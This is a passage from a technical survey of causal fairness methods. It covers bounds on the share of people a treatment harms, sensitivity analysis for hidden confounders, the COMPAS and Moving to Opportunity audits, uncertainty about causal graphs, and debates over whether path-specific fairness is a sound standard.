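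lower bound = the largest value of F₁(t) − F₀(t) over all thresholds

upper bound = 1 − the largest value of F₀(t) − F₁(t) over all thresholds

where a negative largest value counts as zero. Suppose 60% of patients would have a health score of 50 or less with a drug and 45% without it. Then at least 15% must drop from above 50 to 50 or below, so the drug harms at least 15%. If at some other threshold the difference were 20 points in the opposite direction, the drug would help at least 20%, and it could harm at most 80%.

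These formulas are exact for continuous outcomes. Yes-or-no decisions need an adjustment for ties. Yan and colleagues mention this adjustment in a footnote but leave it out for brevity. If half of the applicants are accepted in each case, at most half can lose an acceptance, but the unadjusted formula gives an upper bound of 100%.

Covariates, meaning background facts recorded before the treatment, can narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients are young. With the drug, 30% of the young would score 50 or less, against 10% without it. Among the old, the figures are 50% and 70%. Across the whole population, both figures are 40%, so this threshold alone allows the share harmed to be anything from 0% to 100%. But the group figures show that the drug harms at least 20% of the young and helps at least 20% of the old. Averaging the bounds for the two groups gives a range of 10% to 90%. Yan and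 colleagues prove that this averaging never widens the range. Chikahara and colleagues did not use it, since their bound uses only the overall acceptance rates.

Estimating the bounds is difficult because taking the largest of many noisy differences introduces errors. A plug-in estimate inserts the estimated distributions into the formulas. Yan and colleagues add a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in those distributions. They compared the two approaches in 300 simulated datasets of 5,000 people each. The table gives the results with three covariates, and its exact bounds use the true distributions.

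| Path | Average effect | True share harmed | Exact bounds | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +1.15 | 41.0% | 22.0% to 45.0% | 15.6% to 46.3% |
| Indirect | +0.07 | 22.3% | 17.7% to 79.7% | 12.8% to 85.0% |
| Total | +1.22 | 22.0% | 8.2% to 33.3% | 6.9% to 36.1% |

All three average effects are positive, yet the direct path harms two people in five. For indirect harm, the plug-in range was 92 points wide, the corrected estimate's was 72, and the exact bounds were 62 points apart. Better estimation cannot narrow the exact bounds, because their width comes from not knowing which outcomes belong to the same person. Averages within narrow groups would also have revealed most of the direct harm here, because one recorded covariate almost completely determines whether a person's direct effect is positive or negative.

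Yan and colleagues then applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier analyses had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. The mediator was the family's exposure to neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome was an index of psychological distress. The corrected estimate of the share of participants directly harmed was 32% to 46%. After allowing for sampling error, Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty.

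This figure depends heavily on the estimation method, since the plug-in estimate of the same lower bound was only 12%. It also relies on the assumption that no hidden confounder affects both poverty exposure and distress, which the experiment could not guarantee because it randomised only the vouchers. The estimate of total harm, 34% to 48%, does not need that assumption. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty was 4% to 94%.

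## Bounds with hidden confounders and uncertain graphs: work since 2019

Wu and colleagues computed intervals for people with a known profile, but when a hidden confounder could affect the decision, the intervals were 100 points wide, too wide to judge any decision. Their program also required variables with few values and a causal graph known in advance. Later researchers have tried to address each of these limits. Some assume that the confounding is weak, which narrows the intervals. Others compute bounds for larger or continuous models, or allow for several possible graphs.

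### Assuming that confounding is limited

A sensitivity analysis computes an effect under several assumed strengths of confounding. An expert can then judge whether the strength needed to overturn a conclusion is plausible. The assumed strengths have to come from outside the data, because models with different strengths of confounding can fit the data equally well.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this idea to models with additive noise. A hidden confounder of two variables makes their noise terms correlated. The analyst sets a limit on this correlation and looks for the greatest unfairness within the limit:

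1. Fit the equations as if the noise terms were independent, infer each person's noise terms, and train a predictor that uses nothing else. If the equations are right, the predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit the equations again, this time assuming a correlation p between the noise terms.
3. Use the second set of equations to generate each person's counterfactual record. Infer the noise terms from that record with the first set, and predict again.
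4. Average the squared difference between the two predictions.

The worst case lies at the limit when there are two variables, but a computer has to search for it when there are more, because the correlations restrict each other. For example, if one noise term is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed 0.71.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested the method on American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, with race as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness rose as p went from 0 to 0.1, grew slowly up to 0.9 and then rose again. A survey of staff in the British National Health Service showed a similar pattern. In both datasets, unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which ignored race. But the comparison is uneven, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary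 predictors' unfairness as the distance between their predictions and those of the fair predictor.

The curves also probably do not measure the effect of confounding. Let S be the sensitive attribute, and suppose earlier grades are G = 2S + E and test scores are L = S + 0.5G + F. E and F each have a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden confounder gives them a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who assumes independent noise will fit L = G + noise. Someone with S = 1, E = 1 and F = 1 has G = 3 and L = 3.5, so the analyst infers a noise term of 0.5 for the test. With S = 0 she would have G = 1 and L = 1.5, and the analyst would again infer 0.5. A predictor based on the inferred noise therefore stays fair whatever the correlation. The same is true of curved equations flexible enough to absorb the correlation. The measured unfairness probably comes from restrictions on the fitted equations, such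 as a penalty that shrinks their coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model causes the first rise and numerical instability causes the last.

Path-specific fairness is more fragile. In this example, the true direct influence of S on the test score is 1 point, but the analyst's equation contains none, so a correction along S → L would remove nothing. Kilbertus and colleagues only sketch a path-specific version, in which the predictor uses inferred noise for variables on unfair paths and actual values for those on fair paths.

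### Bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, make no assumption about the form of the equations. Their graph has a sensitive attribute S, a mediator M, a decision Y and recorded background variables Z, and hidden confounders may link S to any of the other three. They use three effects that Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim defined in 2018. For people with a given value s of the attribute, these are:

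Direct effect = P(Y(s1, M(s0)) = 1 | s) − P(Y(s0) = 1 | s)

Indirect effect = P(Y(s0, M(s1)) = 1 | s) − P(Y(s0) = 1 | s)

Spurious effect = P(Y(s0) = 1 | s1) − P(Y = 1 | s0)

The spurious effect is the gap that would remain between the two groups if everyone had s0. It comes from common causes of the attribute S and the decision Y, not from any causal path from S to Y.

A sensitivity parameter Γ, which is at least 1, limits the hidden confounding. For a binary attribute, this means that among people with the same recorded background, any hidden trait is at most Γ times as common in one group as in the other. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. The mediator and the decision can each have their own Γ.

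In an invented example without mediators or background variables, a bank accepts 40% of applicants with s0 and 70% of those with s1. The bounds limit the share of applicants with s1 that it would have accepted if they had had s0. With Γ = 2, the traits that lead to refusal under s0 are at least half as common among applicants with s1 as among those with s0. The bank refuses 60% of applicants with s0, so it would have refused at least 30% of those with s1 and accepted at most 70%. By the same reasoning, it would have accepted at least 20%.

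| Γ | Accepted if applicants with s1 had s0 | Effect of S on them | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30 points | 0 |
| 1.5 | 27% to 60% | 10 to 43 | −13 to 20 points |
| 2 | 20% to 70% | 0 to 50 | −20 to 30 |
| 3 | 13% to 80% | −10 to 57 | −27 to 40 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −30 to 70 | −40 to 60 |

The last row is the 100-point interval that Wu and colleagues found. With a limit, the interval can exclude zero, and the conclusion that s1 helps these applicants holds for any Γ below 2.

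Effects through a mediator require one more step, because a nested counterfactual combines two conditions and a sensitivity model limits only one intervention at a time. Schröder and colleagues first split each effect into a part that the data determine and parts with a single intervention. Let Q be the mediation formula averaged over the background variables:

Q = Σ P(Y = 1 | m, z, s1) × P(m | z, s0) × P(z)

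Let Q⁺ be the highest value of this sum when both conditional probabilities may vary within the limits set by Γ. The upper bound on the direct effect for people with s0 is then

(Q⁺ − P(s1) × Q) / P(s0) − P(Y = 1 | s0)

The subtraction removes the share of the average that comes from people with s1, and the division converts the rest into an average for people with s0. With Γ = 1, Q⁺ equals Q and the expression reduces to Q − P(Y = 1 | s0), the usual estimate. The indirect effect involves the difference between two such sums, so its upper bound combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other.

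### Training a predictor against the worst case

Schröder and colleagues also use the bounds to train a neural network:

1. Fit one model that predicts S from the background variables, and another that predicts the mediator from S and the background variables.
2. Compute the bounds on all three effects for the network's current predictions. The network's output depends only on its inputs, so only the distribution of the mediator is uncertain.
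3. Adjust the network to reduce its prediction errors, with a penalty if either end of an interval lies further from zero than a chosen threshold. Update the weight of the penalty and repeat until every interval is within its threshold.

The table gives the bounds in percentage points for simulated data with a hidden confounder on the direct path, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
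|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 | −2 to 1 |
| Constraint assuming no confounding | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 | 0 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 0 |

Training against the worst case gave the smallest effects, but only partly because it allowed for confounding. Each interval must contain the value computed by assuming no confounding, so in the second row the direct effect computed this way was still 5 to 6 points on average, although the training was meant to remove it. Most of the difference between the last two rows seems to reflect how well the training worked.

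In a test on real data, Schröder and colleagues predicted the sentences of American drug offenders, with race as the sensitive attribute and the offender's history as the mediator. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white than for white offenders, while the robust one predicted similar lengths for both groups. The true effects in these data are unknown, so the researchers could not check whether the bounds hold.

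The choice of Γ remains the weak point. Jung and Kang (2026) avoid such a parameter in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*. They prove a limit on how far the distribution of outcomes after an intervention can differ from the distribution among people who already have the value that the intervention sets. The limit depends only on how common that value is. If 80% of people with a given background have it, for example, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most 20 percentage points. For yes-or-no decisions, this limit cannot give narrower bounds than Balke and Pearl's linear program, whose bounds for the bow graph are already tight. It is more useful for continuous outcomes, which the program cannot handle. But if outcomes can be arbitrarily large, the unseen outcomes of the other 20% could have any average, so a finite bound on the overall average needs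 a further assumption. Jung and Kang's bounds apply to the effects of interventions and do not extend to nested path-specific effects.

### Continuous data and larger models

A linear program over response functions cannot handle continuous variables, because there are infinitely many possible rules. *A Generative Adversarial Framework for Bounding Confounded Causal Effects* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of rules with neural networks. Each setting of a network's parameters is one rule. A second network, the generator, produces a population of rules by turning random noise into parameter settings. Variables with a hidden common cause share the same noise. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generated records from the real ones. Training minimizes or maximizes the effect while keeping the generated records hard to distinguish from the real ones.

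In a simulation with five continuous variables and two hidden confounders, the bounds contained the true effect for all five interventions tested. In the Adult data, Hu and colleagues hid five attributes and bounded the effect of education on income. The effect computed with all attributes was between 4 and 11 points and lay within the bounds in all ten comparisons. Two standard estimates fell outside the bounds.

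Hu and colleagues set these bounds at the mean plus or minus one standard deviation of 50 solutions that fitted the data, because this kind of training may not find the optimum. The bounds are therefore not the true extremes, and a model that falls outside them can still fit the data. The method covers only average effects, and they leave path-specific and counterfactual effects for later work.

When variables have a limited number of values, the obstacle is the number of types. The mathematics course example had 8,192 types with only four binary variables. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim proved in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* that hidden variables with a finite number of values can represent every such model, even if the real hidden causes are continuous. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang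 and Bareinboim (2025) extended this result to nested counterfactuals, including path-specific effects, and showed that 17 values for each hidden variable are enough for four binary variables.

The number 17 is easiest to explain when a single hidden variable affects everything. Four binary variables have 16 possible records. A model must reproduce the 16 frequencies and one value of the effect, which gives 17 linear equations for the shares of the 8,192 types. If these equations have a solution without negative shares, they also have one in which at most 17 shares are above zero. Seventeen hidden states can therefore replace all the types, but we don't know in advance which types they should represent. Searching for those types is no longer a linear program, and Rho and colleagues use random sampling instead.

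Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, try to avoid a new search for each dataset. They generate many random causal models with known answers and train one network to predict the range of possible answers from the data alone. With 400 records, the network's intervals averaged 63 points wide, the same as those of a sampler based on the finite representation, and it took 25 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. In theory the approach works for any counterfactual, but they tested it on only two binary variables, so the test could not include a mediator.

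An exact solution is sometimes still possible. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives conditions on the graph under which a single linear program produces tight bounds. These conditions are necessary and sufficient when no district, meaning a set of variables linked by hidden confounders, has more than two of these confounders. The effect must be a sum or difference of counterfactual probabilities, optionally divided by an observed probability. The path-specific counterfactual effect of Wu and colleagues has this form.

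However, that form alone is not enough. The mathematics example meets the conditions for the population but not for an applicant with a known course and test score, because the effect for that applicant contains a product of unknowns. Bellot's software package, partialid, switches to slower nonlinear methods in such cases.

### When the graph is uncertain

All of these bounds assume a known graph, but an algorithm that learns a graph from data often cannot determine the direction of every arrow. For instance, X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z both imply that X and Z are independent given Y. One could compute bounds for every graph that fits the data, but the number of such graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables.

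In 2026, Su, Tan and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* that knowing which variables the sensitive attribute could affect is enough for counterfactual fairness. In their example, eight graphs fit the data, but only three need checking. Their method, CF-ICG, uses independence tests near the attribute to sort the variables into those the attribute definitely affects, possibly affects and does not affect. For each possible set of affected variables, it assigns those variables their most and least favourable values in a person's profile, as Wu, Zhang and Wu had done for a known graph. It then adjusts a classifier's decisions so that even the worst case stays within 5 points.

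The bounds contained the true effect for all four groups in a simulation. They were 25 to 30 points wide, so at a threshold of 5 points the verdict was clear for only one group. The table shows the results of correcting a classifier on real data.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.7% | 75.3% | 19.3 points | 4.3 points |
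| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.2% | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| Public health insurance | 78.4% | 74.8% | 24.7 | 3.7 |

On Adult, the corrected classifier is slightly less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The unfairness figures are also less certain than they look, because Su and colleagues measured them with a graph picked at random from those that fit the data.

CF-ICG counts every path from the attribute as unfair and does not allow for hidden confounders. A path-specific version would need more information about the graph. For example, the attribute S affects both W and A in S → W → A and in S → A → W, but W influences A in the first graph and A influences W in the second.

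In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) measure how much an audit's result varies between plausible graphs. They resample the data, usually 100 times, learn a graph from each sample and list all the graphs that fit that sample equally well. For each graph, they fit linear equations, generate a counterfactual record for each person and count how many predictions change. Experts can forbid certain arrows.

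In a simulation with one sensitive attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, the result depended heavily on these restrictions. The table shows how many of the people who received an unfavourable prediction from one type of classifier would have received a favourable one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Restriction on the graph | Average | Middle 95% of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 68% |
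| Nothing affects A | 60% | 50% to 71% |
| A does not affect X₁ directly | 0.3% | 0% to 5% |
| A does not affect X₂ directly | 19% | 0% to 64% |

The second and third rows come from the same data and both look precise, but they support opposite conclusions. The ranges show how stable the graph search is under a given restriction, but not whether that restriction is true. They also leave out uncertainty from hidden confounders and from the form of the equations.

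### The COMPAS audit

Rho and colleagues applied their sampler to COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 and reduced every variable to two values, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The sensitive attributes were race (African-American or other), age (over or under 30) and sex. The other variables were the severity of the charge and whether the defendant had more than two prior offences.

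The graph was learned with FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden confounders but leaves some arrows undetermined. Those arrows were settled with background knowledge, for example that a criminal record cannot affect a person's age. In the final graph, age affects the score both directly and through the other variables, sex affects it only through the other variables, and race does not affect it but is related to it through hidden common causes.

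The sampler then works as follows:

1. Give each hidden variable a fixed number of states, all equally likely at first, and choose random rules for the observed variables.
2. For each defendant, draw hidden states that could have produced the record, given the current rules and probabilities.
3. Build new random rules that match the records and hidden states. Draw new probabilities for the states, based on how many defendants are in each.
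4. Calculate the effect in the resulting model.
5. Repeat from step 2. Discard the first 2,000 rounds, keep the next 4,000, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The minimum number of states was 17 for race, 33 for age and 65 for sex. Rho and colleagues used 20, 40 and 70. They first tested the sampler on one simulated dataset with 50,000 records, where the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

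The table gives the COMPAS results in percentage points. A positive number means a larger share of high scores for African-American, older or male defendants. The signs of the direct effects are reversed from the published table so that the three effects add up to the observed gap.

| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
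| Age | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The result for race is precise because it hardly depends on the causal analysis. The graph has no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction. The spurious effect is therefore the difference between the two groups' shares of high scores, which can be computed from the records. Its interval is about as wide as you would expect from sampling error with 6,000 or 7,000 defendants. Rho and colleagues argue that this effect should still count as unfair, but researchers disagree about this.

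Valério and colleagues analyzed COMPAS records with a different graph and reached the opposite conclusion about race. They assumed no hidden variables, and their main analysis also assumed that nothing influences race. Under these assumptions, a statistical link between race and prior convictions must be an effect of race. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race as an input. Of the white defendants whom a classifier predicted not to reoffend, between 26.5% and 42.2% would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American, depending on the classifier. The classifiers, which are separate from the COMPAS tool, used prior convictions as an input. In the graph of Rho and colleagues, race does not affect prior convictions.

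The results for age are much less clear. Rho and colleagues conclude that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score, and the interval in the table supports this. But their text also gives an interval of −23.5 to 0.1 points for a direct effect conditional on age, and one of −0.4 to 9.8 points for the average over everyone. Both can be correct only if the effect is close to zero or has opposite signs in the two age groups. The spurious effect's interval is 42 points wide in the text and 58 in the table.

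Part of this width may come from the sampler. The observed gap between older and younger defendants is known up to a small sampling error, yet it ranges from −34 to −14 points across the sampled models. Rho and colleagues also report that the sampler did not converge for younger defendants with few prior offences.

The method can sometimes determine the sign of an effect for people with a given profile. A woman with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to receive a high score had she been a man, while a woman with more than two prior offences and a felony charge would have been 2 to 41 percentage points less likely. The overall effects of sex do not show this difference.

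### Why these intervals depend on a prior

The intervals in the audit are Bayesian. The sampler starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and the data rule out the models that do not fit. If an effect is unidentified, many models fit equally well, and the prior still determines their relative weights, however much data there is. A 95% interval leaves out the values with the least weight, which may be fully compatible with the data.

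The course and admission example for the bow graph shows how much the choice of prior can matter. The data are consistent with any effect from −35 to 65 points, and the unknowns are the shares of helped or harmed applicants in each of the four cells. Two priors on these shares both fit the data perfectly but give different 95% intervals. If the prior treats every share between none and all as equally likely, independently for each cell, the interval runs from about −14 to 44 points. If it assumes that each cell contains either only such applicants or none, with equal probability, the interval is the full range.

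Rho and colleagues note that the lowest and highest sampled values can approximate the worst case. With enough data and enough samples, these values approach the limits a linear program would find, provided the prior rules out no possible model. Four thousand samples may still miss the extremes if the prior gives them little weight. Bellot and Dhir likewise derive their guarantee from the full range of possible answers, because the prior affects only the weights within that range.

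Rho and colleagues present their method as an improvement on earlier work by Nabi and Shpitser and by Wu and colleagues, which they describe as assuming a linear model. This is incorrect for Wu and colleagues, whose bounds allow any relationship between causes and effects. The "linear" in linear programming means that the problem is linear in the unknown shares of the types. Hu and colleagues, three of whom worked on those bounds, say that the bounds instead require categorical variables, as does the sampler of Rho and colleagues. The sampler can impose independence between hidden variables, which a linear program in general cannot do. But unlike the linear program, it does not guarantee that the reported interval contains every effect compatible with the data.

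## Objections to path-specific fairness as a standard, 2018 to 2026

Someone who knew every equation of a causal model could compute every path-specific effect exactly, but would still have to decide which paths are unfair and which group to take as the baseline. Critics also doubt that changing a person's race or sex has a definite meaning, and some argue that the standard harms the people it is meant to protect.

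### Who decides which paths are unfair

Chiappa and Gillam call the influence of sex through department choice at Berkeley "not unfair", but treat all influence through marital status in the Adult income data as unfair. They give little argument for these judgements, although the verdicts depend on them. Berkeley's admissions pass the fairness test if the path through department choice is fair, because the direct effect is close to zero in Pearl's version of the experiment, but the whole 14-point gap is unfair if that path is unfair. In Zhang, Wu and Wu's test on the Adult data, only the effect through marital status exceeded their threshold, so there is discrimination only if that path is unfair.

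Even a direct path from race to an admission decision can be fair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that considers race directly as a form of affirmative action. The college might still object to the path from race through educational opportunities to test scores, because scores can reflect access to test preparation or cultural bias in the test.

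Plečko and Bareinboim want engineers to measure the effects, and social scientists, policymakers and legal experts to say which ones society accepts. They start from two American legal doctrines. Disparate treatment, which they connect to the direct path, concerns the use of the sensitive attribute itself. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a group, though an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. However, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) warn in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* against equating the direct effect with what American employment law forbids. An employer can violate that law even if sex was only one of several motivating factors.

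*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that lenders publish a labelled graph in advance and attach its digital fingerprint to every decision, to prevent them from relabelling paths after a complaint. Two experts labelled the arrows for the paper's test, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In simulated data with direct discrimination, changing gender along the unfair path reversed 43% of decisions. When the researchers left the direct arrow out of the graph, the figure fell to 1.2%. Publishing the graph in advance therefore does not help if the lender starts with a convenient graph.

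Their measure also classified 39% of decisions as unfair in a simulation where being over 55 was meant to be a proxy for gender. But age does not depend on gender in the published equations, so changing gender should have had no effect along that path.

Some paths seem easier to judge. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for dark-skinned patients, and nobody defends that error. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, studied how much race affects ventilator use through oxygen measurements. They found little effect on the rate of invasive ventilation and a larger effect on its duration. But their mediator includes the patient's true oxygen level as well as the device's error. Any influence of race on true oxygen levels therefore counts toward the effect, even though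 doctors should respond to those levels.

### Whether changing sex or race has a definite meaning

A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that one can change any mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social groups, using religion as an analogy. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, and a researcher sets everyone's worship to Saturday at a synagogue. Under modularity, being Catholic would otherwise mean the same and have the same effects as before. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between hydrogen and water, rather than causal.

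Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same argument to sex and department choice. They hold that part of what sex means in society is that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men. They compare sex discrimination with rejecting people who have attached earlobes, which is irrational and perhaps unkind but lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. The direct path from sex to admission is therefore objectionable because of social patterns that the graph assigns to other paths. They conclude that the distinction between direct and indirect effects cannot settle what counts as discrimination. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a group instead, but do not work out how to use one to judge a decision.

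Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what it would take for "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" to be true. They compare three theories of race:

- Race is a biological trait. One could then imagine changing it alone, but scientists and philosophers have largely discredited this theory.
- Races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
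- Race is a social position that depends on ancestry, appearance and relations of power. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can change such a position and leave the rest of the person as she was.

They do not reject every use of counterfactuals, but they want designers to state which theory of race they adopt, whom they consulted about it and what they hold fixed when they imagine a different Nora.

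Causal modellers have two answers. The first, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann attribute to Pearl among others, is that an intervention need not be possible in practice, because a modeller can always replace an equation in the model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the difficulty is not a practical one. They compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water.

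The other answer is to change how a decision-maker perceives the person. Kusner and colleagues suggested this for race, and Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that change the name on a job application or conceal an applicant's appearance. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what race is, so the perception of race is no clearer than race itself. But an experimenter who changes only the name doesn't have to settle that question, because the difference in decisions is well defined under any theory of race, even if its interpretation is not.

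This second answer works best for the direct path. A different name on the form does not change the applicant's schooling or her choice of department. Perception could change those only if her parents, teachers and friends had seen her differently since childhood, and it is much less clear what would then have stayed the same. The objection is therefore most serious for unfair paths that run through a person's earlier life, including the paths through marital status that Chiappa's method corrects.

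### Which group is the baseline

Chiappa and Gillam took men as the baseline in the Adult test but averaged over both sexes in their altered Berkeley data.

This choice can change decisions. In an invented example, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 64, half of the applicants are men, and an unfair path adds 5 points to every man's score.

| Correction | Ann's score | Bob's score | Hired |
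|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 66 | Bob |
| Women as the baseline | 62 | 61 | Nobody |
| Men as the baseline | 67 | 66 | Both |
| Average of the two | 64.5 | 63.5 | Ann |

All three corrections remove the unfair influence, but each leads to a different decision. If the employer had only one place to fill, the baseline would not matter, because Ann is a point ahead under every correction.

If the unfair influence varies between people, the ranking of applicants can depend on whether the employer treats them all as women or all as men. Suppose the employer adds 1 point per year of experience to a woman's test score and 2 points per year to a man's. Ann has a test score of 50 and ten years of experience, and Bob has a test score of 56 and five years. Bob wins by 61 to 60 if the employer treats both as women, but Ann wins by 70 to 66 if it treats both as men.

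A definition without a baseline, such as the variant that Kusner and colleagues sketched, would allow either rule, as long as the employer applies it to both women and men. In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) draw on moral philosophy to distinguish corrective justice, which restores a victim to the position she had before the wrong, from distributive justice, which divides goods among everyone concerned. An employer that wants to compensate women for past treatment has a reason to take men as the baseline. One that is dividing jobs among new applicants has to decide how much experience is worth for the job, regardless of the applicant's sex.

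### Disparities that arise through common causes

Path-specific effects measure only influence along causal paths that start at the sensitive attribute, so they miss disparities that arise because something else influences both the attribute and the decision. In an example from Rho and colleagues, a defendant's birthplace is related to race because of historical segregation, and it can also affect a risk score. One race may then receive higher scores even though changing a defendant's race would not change the score.

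The framework of Plečko and Bareinboim includes such disparities. Their standard fairness model sorts the variables into the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the mediators and the common causes, which requires fewer assumptions than drawing every arrow. It then divides the observed gap between two groups into Zhang and Bareinboim's direct, indirect and spurious effects. In an invented example, a bank accepts 40% of applicants with s0 and 70% of those with s1:

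| Applicants | Accepted | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Those with s0, as they are | 40% | – |
| The same people, with s1 on the direct path | 45% | 5 points (direct) |
| The same people, with s1 on every path | 55% | 10 points (indirect) |
| Those with s1, as they are | 70% | 15 points (spurious) |

In the last step, both groups have s1 on every path, so the remaining gap comes from common causes. If only the direct path is unfair, the bank meets a threshold of 5 points, although half of the gap is spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that training a predictor to close the total gap almost never makes the separate effects acceptable. For example, a direct effect of 10 points against a group can cancel a spurious effect of 10 points in its favour.

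*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses the decomposition to set a standard: each of the three effects must be zero unless business necessity justifies it. In the COMPAS audit by Rho and colleagues, the whole racial gap was spurious, so the scores would have satisfied path-specific fairness but could have violated this standard. A defender of path-specific fairness can reply that if a defendant would have received the same score had they been of another race, the score was not unfair because of race. Whether this reply is sufficient depends on whether decision-makers should be held responsible for the effects of past segregation.

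One can also judge common causes one at a time. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) reports that almost no tools for this existed and proves the first decomposition that makes no assumption about the form of the equations. Someone must then label each common cause as fair or unfair, as with paths. Researchers have continued to use the three-part division, most recently for text generation in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

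### A policy that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that path-specific fairness makes nearly everyone worse off by their own standards. They consider a college with a limited number of places. Its stakeholders value students who will graduate and may also value admitting students from an underrepresented group, to any degree from not at all to very much. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the same limit is better in the eyes of every stakeholder. Their theorem states that for almost every population, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. It rests on these assumptions:

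- The stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about the weight of diversity.
- The decision uses only the applicant's record and chance.
- The fairness condition has to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant.
- The value of applicants to the stakeholders varies continuously, and an applicant's value under one race does not determine what it would be under another.

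In outline, the proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must have a single cut-off for each group. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, and every stakeholder would approve. With two groups and a fixed number of places, meeting the fairness condition for one kind of applicant fixes both cut-offs. The condition for another kind of applicant then holds only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the population would make it fail.

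In one simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college sees only race and a test score, and the path from race through educational opportunities to the score counts as unfair. The best policy that meets the standard is a lottery. Suppose the college instead admits 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers. If 30% of high scorers would have scored low with different opportunities, their average chance of admission would have been 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% instead of 80%, which violates the standard. As long as any score could have turned into any other, the college can avoid this only by giving applicants the same chance of admission at every score.

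Nilforoshan and colleagues add that the chances of admission must be the same for both races. That does not follow from their definition, which allows race to affect the decision directly in this example, so the college could hold a separate lottery for each race with different odds. But choosing at random within a race still wastes places on weaker applicants.

A smaller invented example shows the downside. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants, half of them from an underrepresented group. Forty applicants in that group have high scores, as do 60 in the other group. High scorers have a 90% chance of graduating, and low scorers have a 50% chance.

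| Policy | Students from the underrepresented group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 70 |
| High scorers only | 40 | 90 |
| Separate cut-offs | 51 | 86 |

The last policy admits all 40 high scorers and 11 low scorers from the underrepresented group, and 49 high scorers from the other group. It produces more graduates and more diversity than the lottery, so every stakeholder prefers it.

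Nilforoshan and colleagues concede some exceptions. If race changes every applicant's score by the same amount, say 10 points, the college can meet the standard with two cut-offs 10 points apart. The theorem also excludes the invertible equations discussed earlier, in which a person's record determines her counterfactual score. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regular effects to be rare. The lottery result does not cover standards that average over people with different records, such as the one behind FIO, although policies that meet those standards are typically still dominated.

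The lottery also results from how little the college knows. In the simulated population, graduation depends on how well prepared a student is, and the effect of race through preparation is fair. If the college could measure preparation directly, it could admit students on that basis and comply with the standard.

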